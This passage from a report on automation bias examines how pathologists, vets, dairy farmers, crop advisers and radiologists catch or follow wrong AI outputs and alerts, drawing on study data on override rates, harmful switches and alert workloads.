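| 5–9 | 7 | 31.7% | 70.2% | 82.6% | 100% |
| 10–24 | 8 | 63.0% | 89.1% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 25–49 | 6 | 85.5% | 93.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 50 or more | 15 | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 40 | 75.8% | 86.6% | 91.7% | 95% |

Assistance helped the pathologists. For tumours with five to nine dividing cells, they put more than two-thirds of readings on the wrong side of the cutoff when working alone, and about one in six with full assistance. But the algorithm alone did better still. With full assistance, the 23 pathologists got 76 of their 920 readings wrong. The algorithm misclassified two of the 40 tumours, equivalent to 46 readings.

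All 30 additional errors were on tumours above the cutoff, where the algorithm was always right, and 28 of them were on tumours with five to nine dividing cells. In these readings, a pathologist declined to count, or overlooked, enough real dividing cells to bring the total below five. The false override rate for tumours above the cutoff was therefore 30 out of 828, or 3.6%. When a model is wrong on only 5% of cases, even a rate this low can add more errors than the pathologists correct.

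The results for the four tumours below the cutoff are harder to interpret. The algorithm got two of the four wrong, and the pathologists got 46 of 92 readings wrong, which is the same proportion. The pathologists may have followed the algorithm every time, or they may have often disagreed with it, correcting its errors and rejecting its correct answers equally often.

Unaided pathologists were right more often on these four tumours, in 75% of readings, but probably because they tended to undercount, which favours the right answer when a tumour's count is low. They tended to choose areas with fewer dividing cells and to overlook some of the cells there. Their accuracy fell to 50% when the algorithm chose the area but had not yet marked any cells, so accepting wrong marks cannot explain the drop. The experiment provides little evidence about how well reviewers protect a dog from a falsely bad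 prognosis because it included only four such tumours, which Bertram and colleagues acknowledge is too few.

Better counting also creates a problem that no reviewer can catch by checking individual cases. The average count rose from 33.5 unaided to 59.6 with full assistance. Researchers derived the prognostic cutoffs from unaided counts, but with assistance, a tumour that would have scored four may score six with no difference in the disease. One published scheme gives its best prognosis only to tumours with a count of zero, which pathologists recorded 63 times unaided and three times with full assistance. Bertram and colleagues conclude that laboratories need new cutoffs, possibly a separate set for each software tool.

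### Errors that the reviewers never saw

The 95% figure overstates the algorithm's accuracy. Bertram and colleagues first ran it on 70 tumours, and in seven it chose an area outside the tumour, such as skin surface, hair follicles or crushed tissue. They excluded all seven. If these had counted as errors, the algorithm would have been right on about 38 of 47 tumours, or 81%. The cases also came from the laboratory that supplied the training images, with the same scanner and staining protocol, so the algorithm would probably make more errors at another laboratory.

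A pathologist would probably notice a counting box drawn over a hair follicle, and catching such errors is a large part of a reviewer's job. Participants in the experiment had no opportunity to do this because they could not move the box. The comparison between 91.7% and 95% therefore covers only cases in which the algorithm had avoided its most obvious mistake. It is good evidence that pathologists add little when they re-examine individual cells for an accurate model, but it does not count against having a pathologist check that the box is on the right tissue. Bertram and colleagues recommend that routine software let the pathologist move the box.

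In Marzahl's experiment, a wrong label stayed unless the expert removed it, whereas Bertram's pathologists had to click on every cell they wanted to count, including those the algorithm had marked. Assistance reduced the number of dividing cells that Bertram's pathologists missed by 38%, from 23,107 to 14,256 across all participants. False detections, in which they counted look-alikes, fell by only 4%, and 14 of the 23 pathologists made more of them with assistance than without it.

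Of the 21 pathologists who answered a survey afterwards, 20 said the displayed confidence values had consciously influenced their decisions, most often when they were unsure about a cell. Many thought the influence had been harmful for difficult cells. The answers suggest that experts can notice that an AI output is influencing them without being able to discount it.

### Giving up a right answer

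Neither experiment shows how often an expert starts with the right answer and abandons it after seeing the AI's. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tried to count these cases. They asked 28 pathology staff (25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician) to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of human breast and bowel cancer, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI was a real model, highly accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the others.

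One common method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. They called a switch harmful if a correct first estimate became wrong after a wrong AI output, and helpful if a wrong first estimate became correct after a correct AI output. Among 560 aided estimates, they found 38 harmful switches and 29 helpful ones.

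The participants' average error still fell with AI, from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose the true figure is 80% and a pathologist moves from 95% to 85%. The error shrinks by ten points, but the sample was suitable for sequencing either way. If the true figure is 27% and the pathologist moves from 28% to 24%, the error grows by only two points, but the laboratory may now reject a usable sample. A laboratory should therefore evaluate a tool at the threshold where its own decisions change. Here, the difference between 38 and 29 is small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that the AI did net harm at the threshold.

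### What the "7%" measures

The 38 harmful switches are 6.8% of the 560 aided estimates, and "7%" has become the best-known result of this research. It first appeared in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), a short report on the same experiment. The experiment involved no patients, although an article in The Pathologist, a trade magazine, quotes a description of the figure as "real patients receiving wrong answers". The percentage depended as much on the AI's accuracy on these images as on the pathologists' behaviour.

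A harmful switch can happen only when the AI is wrong, but the 560 estimates include those for which it was right. Measuring how reviewers respond to wrong output requires dividing the harmful switches by the number of estimates for which the AI was wrong, which the papers do not give for the 25% threshold. That number could fall anywhere in a wide range. Each image had 28 readers, so 38 harmful switches require at least two images on which the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold.

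| Images on which the AI was wrong (hypothetical) | Wrong outputs shown | Share followed by a harmful switch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 56 | 68% |
| 4 of 20 | 112 | 34% |
| 8 of 20 | 224 | 17% |

The same 7% could describe experts who gave way to most wrong outputs or to only one in six. Subtracting either share from one would overstate the catch rate, because the shares leave out participants who were wrong at first and stayed wrong with the AI's support. Rosbach and colleagues note that their figure falls within the 6% to 11% that an earlier review by Goddard and colleagues reported for other medical specialties. The similarity means little unless the systems in those studies were wrong about as often.

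The numerator may also include switches that the AI did not cause. The two estimates were two weeks apart, and people who estimate tumour percentages by eye do not always give the same answer twice. A pathologist who said 28% in the first round might have said 23% in the second without any AI. If the AI happened to be wrong on the same side, this ordinary inconsistency counts as a harmful switch. It can also produce switches that count as helpful.

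A control group that made both rounds of estimates without AI would have shown how many switches to expect from inconsistency alone. Another rough check is to count the changes that went against the AI, such as a correct first estimate that became wrong although the AI was right. If there were 20 of those, it would be hard to blame the AI for all 38 harmful switches. A clinic that tests its own staff can avoid this problem by recording a first opinion and then showing the AI output for the same case a minute later, although people who have just given an answer may be more reluctant to change it.

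### How far the AI moves an estimate

Because tumour percentage is a number, Rosbach and colleagues could also measure how far people moved towards the AI when they did not cross the threshold. The weight of advice, which is (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*) for a first estimate *I*, an AI estimate *A* and a final estimate *F*, misbehaves in some cases. It is negative if the person moves away from the AI, exceeds 1 if the person overshoots, and has no value if the first estimate equals the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

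normalised weight = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

For the crop adviser who went from 10% to 15% after the app displayed 30%, both formulas give 0.25. If the adviser had instead gone down to 5%, the first formula would give −0.25 and the second, normalised formula would give 5 / (25 + 5) = 0.17. The normalised formula therefore counts a move away from the AI as mild reliance on it. When the two estimates are two weeks apart, random changes of mind in either direction raise the normalised score.

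The average normalised weight was 0.51. In a regression estimating how much each input contributed to the final answer, the participant's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. By comparison, people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice from other people, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an algorithm moved about 54% of the way towards its advice.

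A weight near a half is sensible if the AI and the pathologist are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, but not necessarily otherwise. Rosbach and colleagues therefore also calculated the weight separately for advice that was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate (0.74) and advice that was further away (0.30). This suggests the pathologists could partly tell better advice from worse, but they still moved almost a third of the way towards the worse advice.

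Part of that contrast would appear even if nobody had seen the AI's output. Suppose the true value is 40%, a specialist's first estimate was 60% and the AI's estimate is 42%. When the specialist reassesses the image two weeks later, the new estimate will probably be closer to 40%, so it will seem to have moved towards the AI's. The same effect inflates the overall weight of 0.44, because the specialist's and the AI's estimates are based on the same image and both tend towards the true value. The AI probably does influence specialists, but these figures are better read as upper estimates of how much.

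### Time pressure and experience

Participants did half of the images in each round under a ten-second countdown. The image blurred near the end, but they could still answer after time ran out. There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. The average error in these cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. However, with so few cases and so much variation among them, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

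The effect on reliance is better supported because the comparison uses nearly all of the estimates. The normalised weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. This increase was not obviously harmful, since using the AI helped participants overall. Under the countdown, their average error was 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with the AI. A vet or pathologist who is short of time will rely on the output whether it is right or wrong, so the result depends on how often it is right. A countdown on each image also differs from the pressure of a working day, which comes from the number of cases still waiting.

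More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Across four levels of experience, from under five years to over 15, the normalised weight fell by about 0.06 per level, or 0.18 in total, though only two participants were in the lowest level. Relying less on the AI does not by itself make experienced reviewers better, and Bertram and colleagues found that experience made no appreciable difference to how well their pathologists identified dividing cells. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a mammogram experiment in which experience also weakened the effect of wrong suggestions but did not remove it.

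Participants who were more confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident in the aided round relied on it more. The second finding may mean that people feel surer of an answer when it matches the AI's. Either way, a reviewer's confidence after seeing the AI output is a poor guide to which cases need rechecking.

### When the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake

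The team examined that possibility in a further analysis of the same 28 people, *When two wrongs don't make a right* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2025). The paper concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A pathologist who has overestimated the tumour percentage might take an AI output that is also too high as confirmation.

Rosbach and colleagues compared two groups of estimates that were wrong by more than five points in both rounds. In the first group, the AI was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate and wrong in the same direction. In the second, it was further away. Experts gave the AI a weight of 0.60 in the first group and 0.43 in the second, and their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.87 and 3.24 respectively. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that agreement with the AI leads experts to give it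 more weight and feel surer of a wrong answer.

The difference in weights is weaker evidence than it looks. When the first estimate and the AI's are close together, a regression can hardly separate their influence on the final answer, and the uncertainty on the 0.60 is so large that the two weights are statistically indistinguishable. The paper's other main result is that people ended up closer to the AI when they had started closer to it. As the paper notes, this would also happen if everyone moved the same fraction of the way towards the AI's estimate, however close they started. The analysis also excludes every case where the AI helped someone reach a nearly correct answer.

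The difference in confidence does not depend on the regression, although the images on which people and software agree may simply be easier to judge with confidence. This difference is the more useful finding for a laboratory, because a reviewer who makes the same mistake as the AI may feel no doubt, and a rule that requires a second opinion only when the two disagree will miss the case.

### From pathologists to vets in general practice

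None of the papers on this experiment reports how many of the 28 participants worked with animals. The confirmation-bias paper lists many co-authors at veterinary schools or animal hospitals, and the team recruited participants through its own professional network, so a good share were probably vets. But the tissue was human and the participants had no clinical history to consult, so the results are best treated as evidence about pathologists in general. The studies by Marzahl and Bertram used animal tissue, and Bertram's is the only one that reports veterinary credentials for every participant. The same research group has since written a broader introduction for both professions, *Cognitive biases in AI-assisted medical decision making* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026).

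No general-practice vet read X-rays or used a language model in any of these experiments, so any catch rate for that setting is an extrapolation. The safest result to extrapolate from is the pattern across Marzahl's tasks, where wrong labels did little harm when experts could see the answer at a glance and a great deal when the target was rare and ambiguous. For a vet without specialist training, a partial obstruction on an abdominal X-ray is much more like a dividing cell than like an asthma cell. If the vet has only the image, it would be optimistic to assume a catch rate above the 23% to 28% that trained pathologists achieved on their hard task. A vet who examines the dog and repeats the X-ray has evidence that none of these pathologists had, and could do far better.

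Veterinary radiologists knew of a similar problem before AI. *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction* describes "satisfaction of report", in which a reader misses a finding because an earlier report did not mention it, and calls this one of the most dangerous types of error because it passes from one examination to the next. An AI report could have the same effect if it arrives before the vet has looked at the X-ray. The paper also describes readers who stop searching after finding one abnormality. If an AI service correctly reports an enlarged liver, the vet might therefore be less likely to find a stone in the intestine.

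Checking advice from a language model is less like the task in the microscope experiments. A pathologist who doubts a label can look at the cell underneath it, but a vet who reads three fluent paragraphs about a vomiting dog has to work out which statements came from the record and which are general knowledge before checking them for errors.

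## What farmers and crop advisers do with automated alerts and recommendations

A vet usually reviews one AI report at a time, about an animal already in the room, and if the vet is busy and does nothing, the report stands. A dairy farmer with a herd-monitoring system gets a daily list of cows and has to decide which to check. A busy farmer who does nothing about an alert has in effect overridden it, perhaps without having read it.

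### Believing an alert and checking the cow

Eckelkamp and Bewley (2020), in *On-farm use of disease alerts generated by precision dairy technology*, followed 1,171 cows on four commercial farms in Kentucky for a year. A leg tag measured each cow's steps and lying time, and a collar measured her eating time. The software raised an alert when any of these fell at least 30% below her own ten-day average. The software used a simple rule rather than a trained model, but the farmer still faces the same decision about how to respond to an alert.

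The system raised 24,012 alerts, or about 16 per farm per day. The farmers believed 55% of them and doubted 8%, but went to look at the cow after only 21%. That share ranged from 2% to 45% between farms, and over time farmers became more likely to ignore alerts completely.

Eckelkamp and Bewley's conference abstract, *Producer perception of precision dairy monitoring technology health alerts*, breaks the responses down by farm, using a slightly larger count of 25,027 alerts. The last row of the table is calculated from the abstract's counts.

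| | Farm 1 | Farm 2 | Farm 3 | Farm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed, cow checked | 2% | 7% | 28% | 44% |
| Believed, cow not checked | 42% | 45% | 32% | 17% |
| Doubted, cow not checked | 4% | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| No response | 52% | 38% | 20% | 38% |
| Share of believed alerts that led to a check | 4% | 14% | 47% | 73% |

Farm 3 doubted a fifth of its alerts and Farm 1 doubted hardly any, but Farm 3 checked far more cows than Farm 1. A survey of these farmers' trust in the system would have poorly predicted how they used it.

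Farmers can believe an alert without checking the cow, because the alert only shows a change in behaviour. A farmer can accept that a cow ate a third less than usual and still think she is healthy, because the day was hot or the hoof trimmer came. Farmers gave both of these reasons for not checking, and also said that some changes were too small to worry about and that they had no time. Better software might filter out alerts caused by hot days, but a farm that has no time to check needs fewer alerts or more staff.

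These figures do not include how many of the unchecked cows were sick, so they give neither a catch rate nor a false override rate. The 21% that farmers checked might have included every sick cow. Farmers seem to have chosen somewhat sensibly, because they were more likely to believe and check alerts about cows that had recently calved, which are at high risk of disease, and alerts based on several behaviours at once. But they were also more likely to do so during the working week and on days with 20 alerts or fewer, though neither the day nor the number of alerts changes how sick a cow is.

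### Why most alerts are false when a disease is rare

A farmer who ignores most alerts may be responding reasonably to their quality. *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis* reports on visits to Bavarian farms with milking robots that issue alerts for mastitis, an inflammation of the udder. Among 1,831 cows on farms with one brand of robot, 70 had clinical mastitis, meaning that the milk or udder had visibly changed. At the best alert setting, the robots flagged 61.4% of the sick cows and 10.7% of the others. That makes 43 correct alerts and 188 false ones, so about four in five were false.

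The problem is worse for a system that screens every cow every day, because very few cows fall ill on any one day. Suppose a herd of 400 cows has 59 new cases of clinical mastitis a year, and two different sensors would each detect 95% of them.

| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Cow-days without a new case | 145,941 | 145,941 |
| False alerts in a year | 1,459 | 146 |
| Correct alerts in a year | 56 | 56 |
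| Share of alerts that are right | 4% | 28% |

The first sensor comes close to a proposed standard for detecting severe mastitis, which asks for a sensitivity above 95% and a specificity above 99%. According to the review *Application of precision livestock farming*, only a small proportion of systems approach that standard. Yet 96% of this sensor's alerts would be false. If each check took five minutes, the farm would spend 126 hours a year on them, more than two hours for every case found. (The calculation treats each day's alerts as new. In practice, one healthy cow with odd habits may account for many of them, and a farmer soon learns to skip her.)

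A specification sheet that gives only sensitivity and specificity doesn't show this workload. *Biosensors in precision livestock farming in dairy production* recommends that vendors also report how many alerts to expect at the disease rates found on real farms. Buyers can ask for that number for a herd the size of their own, along with the share of alerts that will be correct.

Farms can also adjust the alert threshold on most commercial systems, according to Penn State Extension's *Precision Livestock Farming*, which adds that some makers based their defaults on smaller European herds with outdoor access. A large herd that lives indoors next to the milking parlour walks less and may set off many false alerts under those defaults. A stricter threshold reduces false alerts but misses more sick cows, so the farm should compare the alerts it would lose with its treatment records before choosing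 one. Penn State Extension also advises farms to decide who responds to each kind of alert and what that person should do. This takes little effort, and more than a third of the Kentucky alerts got no response.

### What farms do after they check

*A Literature Review of Modeling Approaches* warns, in its discussion of milking robots, that false alerts can also lead to needless treatment. The best recent figures come from *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System*, in which Pries, Nankemann and colleagues (2026) followed 102 mastitis alerts on nine German dairy farms during 2025. The alerts came from smaXtec, a commercial system whose sensor sits in the cow's second stomach and measures temperature and movement. AI software looks for departures from the cow's normal pattern. Farm staff examined each flagged cow, sent milk samples to a laboratory and reported any mastitis that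 appeared over the next four days.

Of the 102 alerts, 40 (39%) concerned a cow that had clinical mastitis or developed it in that time. This is a good result by the arithmetic above, since the 400-cow herd would need a specificity of more than 99.9% per cow per day to match it. But a system can produce few false alarms by missing a lot of disease, and Pries and colleagues could not measure how many cases this one missed, because nobody systematically examined the unflagged cows.

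All nine farms verified alerts with at least one other method, most often a quick test of the milk, before treating the cows.

| | Clinical mastitis (40) | No clinical mastitis (62) |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics, with or without an anti-inflammatory drug | 34 (85%) | 7 (11%) |
| Anti-inflammatory drug only | 6 (15%) | 32 (52%) |
| No treatment | 0 | 23 (37%) |

The farms caught 23 of the 62 false alerts (37%) if any treatment of a cow without clinical mastitis counts as an error, and 55 (89%) if only antibiotic treatment does. They had more reason to hesitate over antibiotics because German law allows farm staff to give them only on a vet's prescription or instructions.

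Both figures are uncertain. Some of the 62 cows may have had a fever from another cause, for which an anti-inflammatory drug was a sensible choice. As Pries and colleagues note, treatment may also have stopped mastitis from developing, in which case a correct alert would be counted as false. The 89% may be too high because the same staff judged whether a cow had mastitis and decided whether to give her antibiotics, and someone who has just given antibiotics has a motive to record mastitis. The study included only alerts for which the farm had sent a milk sample, so it cannot show how many alerts these farms normally ignore. The manufacturer supplied the contacts for eight of the nine farms.

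On the day of the examination, 81 of the flagged cows had no clinical mastitis, but 19 of them developed it within four days. A farmer who saw normal milk and permanently dismissed the alert would have been wrong almost one time in four. A checking procedure should therefore include a second look a day or two later.

Seven of the nine farms used the alerts as their main way of detecting mastitis, which exposes them to omission errors. *Using precision tools to manage and evaluate the effects*, a study of 60 beef heifers, illustrates the risk. A monitoring system raised 146 alerts about 34 of the heifers, but only three of those animals needed treatment, all for foot rot. Staff found nine more heifers with foot rot that the system had not flagged. A farm that inspected only the flagged animals would have checked 31 that did not need treatment and missed nine of the 12 that did.

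### What growers and crop advisers say they want

Crop apps usually make only occasional recommendations, such as to spray the wheat this week, and the grower can follow them, ignore them or ask someone else. Most of the research is about whether growers and their advisers want such recommendations at all.

Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?*, surveyed 250 German farmers about advice on spraying wheat with fungicide. Most wanted an AI tool to outperform a human adviser by 11% to 30% before they valued the two equally. If both performed equally well, the tool had to be 21% to 56% cheaper.

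An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools*, explains where these numbers come from. Each farmer saw three pairs of offers, one from a human adviser and one from an AI tool, and stated what they would pay. Both offers needed the same data and took the same time, and each offer's advice had improved a farm's economic result in 85%, 90% or 95% of past cases. The largest advantage farmers could see for the AI was therefore 95% against 85%, or about 12% in relative terms, so most of the range from 11% to 30% is an extrapolation. A tool cannot be 30% better than an adviser who succeeds 90% of the time, because its success rate would have to exceed 100%. For farmers at that end of the range, the result means that no AI tool would be good enough. The aversion was also stronger among farmers who were more anxious about AI in general, which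 suggests that it partly reflects an attitude to the technology rather than an estimate of how often the tool is wrong.

Crop advisers seem less opposed to AI, as long as they stay in charge. The University of Vermont describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 advisers across North America evaluated AI tools that differed in cost, accuracy, spatial precision, data requirements and data ownership. The advisers liked tools that let them edit recommendations and verify them in the field. They also preferred satellite-based tools that needed little manual input over more accurate tools that required extensive data collection on the farm. These preferences may conflict, because an adviser who collects data in a field also sees the crop, while a satellite-based tool gives nobody a reason to visit.

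Neither study measures whether anyone would catch a wrong recommendation. A farmer who distrusts the advice in general rejects correct advice along with wrong advice, and an adviser who insists on being able to edit recommendations may rarely do so, or may change recommendations that were correct.

People's stated views on AI may not predict whether they follow its advice. In a case reported in August 2026, a 67-year-old farmer in the Chinese province of Anhui asked a chatbot how to deal with weeds and pests in his sesame. According to TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI*, he had previously expressed misgivings about AI, but he followed the advice without verifying it and lost 24.7 acres (10 hectares) of seedlings. The OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026) gives the area as 150 acres, probably because someone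 mistook 150 mu, a Chinese unit, for acres.

The app displayed a warning that its output might be incorrect and needed verifying, according to Strip-Till Farmer. The warning helped as little as the word "Verify" on the instructions in Skitka's experiment. Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* reports that when the farmer asked what had gone wrong, the chatbot named one of the chemicals it had recommended as a possible cause. The OECD says the crop died overnight, so a trial on a single row would have exposed the error by the next morning. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it is an example of a commission error by someone whom a survey might have classed as averse to algorithms.

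### Wrong diagnoses in front of crop advisers

No published study appears to have given agronomists, extension officers or plant pathologists a set of AI diagnoses containing known errors and counted how many they corrected, as the planted-error experiment did with pathologists. The existing work consists of a discussion of imaginary cases, some tests of people and apps working separately, and a few projects in which experts review a chatbot's answers.

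In *Situational Vulnerability and Social Firewalls*, Porfírio, Santos and Madeira (2026) discussed scenarios with four senior agronomists and nine students in Portugal. In one, an AI detects mildew on a vine but the agronomist finds no symptoms in the field. The agronomists were comfortable contradicting the AI about this familiar disease. They were less sure about a rare disease, and one admitted being more inclined to trust the AI in that case. Even experienced participants said they would doubt their own observations if the AI reported 95% confidence. They also expected to recheck every alert in the first year and fewer later.

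This is evidence about what a few people expect they would do. None of them had used such a tool in their daily work, and people tend to be poor judges of their own vigilance. The scenarios also don't establish whether the AI or the agronomist is right, since an infected plant can look healthy. Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, compared two cassava experts' visual diagnoses with laboratory tests. The experts saw no symptoms of brown streak disease in nine of the 44 plants that carried the virus, so an agronomist who overrules the AI after finding no symptoms may be wrong.

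Mrisho and colleagues mainly studied Nuru, a free phone app that diagnoses cassava diseases without an internet connection. They tested the app and its intended users on the same 170 photographs of leaves, using the consensus of ten experts as the reference diagnosis.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Researchers trained in cassava diseases | 86% |
| Nuru, 2020 version | 65% |
| Extension officers with training | 49% |
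| Extension officers without training | 32% |
| Farmers with training | 23% |
| Farmers without training | 12% |

These figures are six years old, and the app may well have improved since. They still illustrate the difficulty of reviewing a model that is more accurate than the reviewer. An officer who overrode the app at every disagreement would be correct 49% of the time, the same as without the app. To improve on the app, an officer would have to know which disagreements to act on. The study did not test this, because the officers and the app worked separately.

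Using Nuru did not make officers better at judging its diagnoses either. In a second test, a training course raised officers' accuracy from 35% to 50%, but it was still about 50% after two weeks of using the app. Wosula, Mbilinyi and colleagues later gave the app to 30 officers in Tanzania and Zambia (*Scaling of digital extension tools (PlantVillage NURU app)*, 2024). Both the officers and the app often misdiagnosed cassava green mite damage, so an officer's agreement with Nuru about mites adds little assurance that the diagnosis is right.

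An officer can probably help more by giving the app better evidence. With one leaf per plant, Nuru recognised at most a third of the plants that experts had identified as having brown streak. With six leaves, three high on the plant and three low, it recognised 73%. The upper leaves of a diseased plant often look healthy, so an officer who knows the disease and photographs the lower ones prevents an error that checking the first photograph would not reveal.

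### Expert checks on farm chatbots

eTrade for all states that in most current uses of generative AI in farming, extension agents or agronomists examine the answers before farmers see them. If so, a great many people are already doing this job, but figures on how well they do it are scarce.

The most detailed figures come from Ghana. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts advice on crop pests and sends each draft to an extension officer to approve or edit. During training sessions, officers reviewed 135 drafts. They approved 102 unchanged, edited 14 without affecting the advice, and changed the substance of 19. Li and colleagues conclude that the first two groups, 85.9% of the drafts, were correct.

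That conclusion assumes that the officers caught every error, because the study counts a draft as correct if an officer accepted it. The 19 changes give an override rate of 14.1%, but that rate alone doesn't show what share of the errors the officers caught. Many of the edits added useful details the draft had left out, such as a local brand name or the amount of pesticide per knapsack sprayer, which is different from noticing a wrong diagnosis.

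The paper also states that officers noticed mistakes in nearly half of the cases, but that figure comes from a questionnaire in which the 30 officers rated how far they agreed that they had noticed cases where the AI was wrong. An officer who saw one mistake in 50 drafts could agree, so the figure doesn't measure the share of cases in which officers noticed mistakes, and it need not contradict the 14.1%.

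Errors that pass review matter more in this system than in most, because it stores approved advice and reuses it for similar questions. In a simulation with 1,240 queries, 59.6% got a stored answer. A wrong dose that one officer approves could therefore reach many farms as expert-approved advice. The officers are stretched, each supporting an average of about 1,480 farmers. Farmers in the same project said they trusted advice more when an officer had approved it, which is a benefit only if the officer has checked it.

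Software can do part of the checking. *KrishokTech* (2026), a Bengali advisory system, compares every dose in a draft with the source passage and the permitted range, and deletes the sentence if the dose fails. Fatigue does not affect this check, and it covers the calculation errors that a reviewer is likely to overlook after confirming a diagnosis. But because it checks only doses, it passes a correct dose of fungicide even if the disease is bacterial.

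Other projects use experts but don't measure how many of the model's errors they catch. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026), a project in Bihar, India, four experts score chatbot answers, and two of them independently score 20% of the answers to see how well they agree. The scoring produces reference answers for training and testing a model. It doesn't check advice before it reaches a farmer, though such a check would do well to copy the double scoring. In *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?*, Walters (2026) reports that a plot managed by ChatGPT-4o finished in the top third for yield in a Nebraska farming competition. The researchers occasionally adjusted its recommendations, but Walters doesn't report how many adjustments they made or what effect these had, so the yield can't be credited to the AI alone.

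A large experiment on how farmers respond to wrong advice would be feasible. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) is a registered randomised trial of AI advice with 1,680 households in 240 Nigerian villages. It tests whether information about risk improves fertiliser decisions, not whether farmers notice errors.

### A needless spray and an untreated outbreak

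Growers and advisers also have good reasons not to treat all errors alike. Suppose a fungicide costs €50 per hectare and fully prevents an outbreak that would otherwise destroy €300 of wheat per hectare. Spraying then pays whenever the chance of an outbreak is above 50/300, or about 17%. To decide whether to override an app that advises against spraying, a grower needs to know how often that advice is right.

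| | Advice right 90% of the time | Advice right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of following "don't spray" | €30 | €60 |
| Cost of spraying anyway | €50 | €50 |
| Cheaper on average | Follow | Override |

In the second column, the grower is better off spraying every time, even though the app is right in four cases out of five. A simple count would classify those four sprays as false overrides and make the grower look like a bad reviewer. In the first column, following the advice is cheaper on average, but a grower who could not survive a bad season might still pay the extra €20 as insurance.

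Advisers weigh the risks differently from farmers, because the farmer pays for the spray but the adviser gets blamed for an outbreak. The agronomists in Porfírio and colleagues' discussion said that a missed disease would be worse for them than a false alarm, since everyone can see the damage. One pointed out that a farmer achieves nothing by shouting at the machine but can threaten an adviser that way. This pressure probably keeps advisers alert, but mainly to missed disease. They have a strong reason to question a recommendation not to spray and little reason to question a recommendation to spray. Experience will tend to reinforce this habit, because an outbreak after a skipped spray is obvious, while a needless spray looks like a success.

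The bias matters because much of the benefit of these tools comes from avoiding unnecessary sprays. Massfeller and colleagues cite research in which decision tools could halve fungicide use, compared with spraying by the calendar, without increasing the risk of disease. A grower who sprays whenever the tool recommends it, and also when the tool advises against it, would lose that saving. The extra spraying would also add to the damage fungicides do to wildlife, and neither the grower's nor the adviser's accounts include that damage. It is unclear how often growers do this. Massfeller and colleagues note that fewer farmers adopt such tools than their developers expected, but adoption figures do not show whether farmers who have a tool follow it.

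The German dairy farms did something similar, giving anti-inflammatory drugs to 60% of the cows without clinical mastitis but antibiotics to only 11%. People seem to accept a wrong alert more readily when acting on it is cheap. An advisory service measuring its catch rate therefore needs at least two figures, one for wrong advice to treat and one for wrong advice to wait, and should expect the first to be lower.

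## What other professions show about experts and wrong advice

Apparently no planted-error experiment has tested general-practice vets or crop advisers, so the nearest evidence comes from doctors, radiologists and soldiers. In some experiments, these professionals gave up sound judgements after seeing wrong advice, while in others they made little use of predictions that were better than their own.

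### Following wrong advice

In an influential early experiment in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps decide a patient's next steps, with a suggested category on the screen. According to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, the suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of correct ratings by the radiologists' level of experience.

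| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on such cases would not learn which of them could reject a wrong suggestion.

The drop of up to 60 points overstates the harm, because it compares readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones, rather than to unaided readings. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated half of the mammograms correctly alone, the right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 points and the wrong ones lowered it by about 30. The researchers also supplied the suggestions themselves and presented them as AI output, and the first ten were correct, which gave readers a reason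 to trust the rest.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did measure unaided performance. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Readers missed about 29% of these cancers when reading alone, and the absence of an AI mark roughly doubled that share by leading to omission errors.

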